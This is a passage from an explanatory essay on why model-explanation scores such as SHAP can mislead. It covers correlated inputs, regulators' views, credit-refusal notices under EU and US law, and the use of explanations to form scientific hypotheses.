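Cickovic and Serafino conclude that even mild correlation does serious damage. However, the correlation may be stronger than the median of 0.20 suggests, because some pairs of variables were more strongly correlated and pairwise correlations can understate multicollinearity.

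The test also compares the scores with the weights in the data, not with the inputs each model relied on. If a model relied on a correlated stand-in, the test would count a high score for the stand-in as an error, even though the score would describe the model correctly. The results are therefore strong evidence against using these scores to find out what drives an outcome, but weaker evidence that the scores misdescribe the models. The post draws both conclusions.

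A customer's question can also go unanswered when an explanation only scores single inputs. Cickovic and Serafino mention the Apple Card, where in 2019 women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. An attribution method scores only the model's inputs, so it would give gender no score. Cickovic and Serafino suggest scoring inputs in groups and examining how changing the inputs changes the model's output.

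### What regulators know about the limits

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, advise financial regulators on models that are hard to explain. They list five limitations of current explanation methods:

- An explanation may not match how the model reached its decision.
- A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation.
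- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- There is no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

The list, which they describe as incomplete, does not include reading a correct score as a cause. In one of their examples, from guidance for insurance supervisors, a customer learns that driving history had a 40 per cent impact on the premium, vehicle type 30 per cent and location 20 per cent. These figures describe how much each input contributed, but the customer could easily read them as causes and expect to save a fifth of the premium by moving house. The premium in another area could be higher.

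Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think regulators may have to accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that firms manage the risks. They do not recommend banning models that are hard to explain.

### Why a reason for refusal is not advice

A rejected applicant who reads "high debt" will probably conclude that paying off debt would help. An invented lender shows how this can go wrong. It calculates a score from debt and savings, both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 600:

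score = 600 − 2 × debt + 3 × savings

| | Debt | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 10 | 10 | 610 |
| Rejected applicant | 30 | 5 | 555 |
| The same applicant after using the savings to pay off debt | 25 | 0 | 550 |

The rejected applicant's marginal Shapley values are −40 for debt and −15 for savings, so "high debt" is the correct main reason. But if the applicant uses all their savings to pay off debt, the score falls by another 5 points, because the model gives more weight to savings than to debt.

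Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may suit ordinary customers better, such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". For the invented applicant, the debt would have to be 75 per cent lower, at £7,500. This is more informative than "high debt" because it gives the change needed for approval. But the figure is correct only if savings stay at £5,000, so it is useful only if the applicant can pay off the debt with other money. The lender may also replace the model before the applicant tries again.

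The applicant may also want to know whether having less debt would make it easier to keep up the payments. The applicant cannot learn this from the model's score. If people with unstable incomes tend to borrow more, debt may predict missed payments partly because it is a sign of unstable income, which paying off the debt would not change.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them significantly. The right has exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

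The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this second right in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit assessment in Austria. It ruled that a company must explain intelligibly which procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. A court may accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. These rights are separate from the right to explanations in the AI Act.

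In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific main reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Under the rule's official commentary, lenders do not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

These duties concern a decision the lender has already made, so a lender can meet them with a correct claim about its model. They do not require the lender to advise applicants on how to get approved next time or how to avoid missing payments. Lenders could prevent some misunderstandings by stating these limits in the notice and by saying what they assumed would stay the same in any counterfactual.

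Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed the guidelines for banks on managing model risk from authorities in five countries. They found that the guidelines do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility towards customers affected by a model's output.

### Finding faults and suggesting hypotheses

Despite these misreadings, the methods are useful for finding faults, because a person who knows what the model does can judge whether it makes sense. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' survey asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" That question could have led directly to the altered ages. The participant did not have to know what causes high incomes to see that a sudden jump at 38 was implausible.

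Scientists also use explanations to look for ideas. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found 56 papers that used explanation methods for scientific discovery, 39 of which used SHAP. The true number is probably higher, because a language model sorted the papers first and may have missed some.

Wang and colleagues think researchers should use explanations to form hypotheses, then test those hypotheses with more rigorous methods. In their simulations, SHAP and LIME often gave reasonable results on average but sometimes went badly wrong, even when the model predicted well. Of the properties of the data, correlation between inputs was the main source of error. They suggest training several equally accurate models and comparing the explanations. When the explanations agreed, they were more likely to match the true relationships, especially the relative importance of the inputs.

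Agreement among models is a sensible way to decide which ideas to test first, but those ideas still need testing. If a hidden confounder affects the data, every accurate model may give a high score to the same input even though it has no effect on the outcome. This could easily happen with the bug reports in the subscription example.

The test also needs evidence other than the data that suggested the idea. A biologist who finds that a gene has a high score can switch it off in some cells and compare them with cells where it is still on. If the cells don't differ, the false lead has wasted one experiment, whereas a doctor who treated the score as proof might have given patients a useless drug. It is harder to notice when a ranking leads researchers to overlook an important gene. In Cickovic and Serafino's simulations, some of the strongest inputs fell out of the top ten, so a laboratory that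 tests only the highest-ranked genes may miss one that matters.
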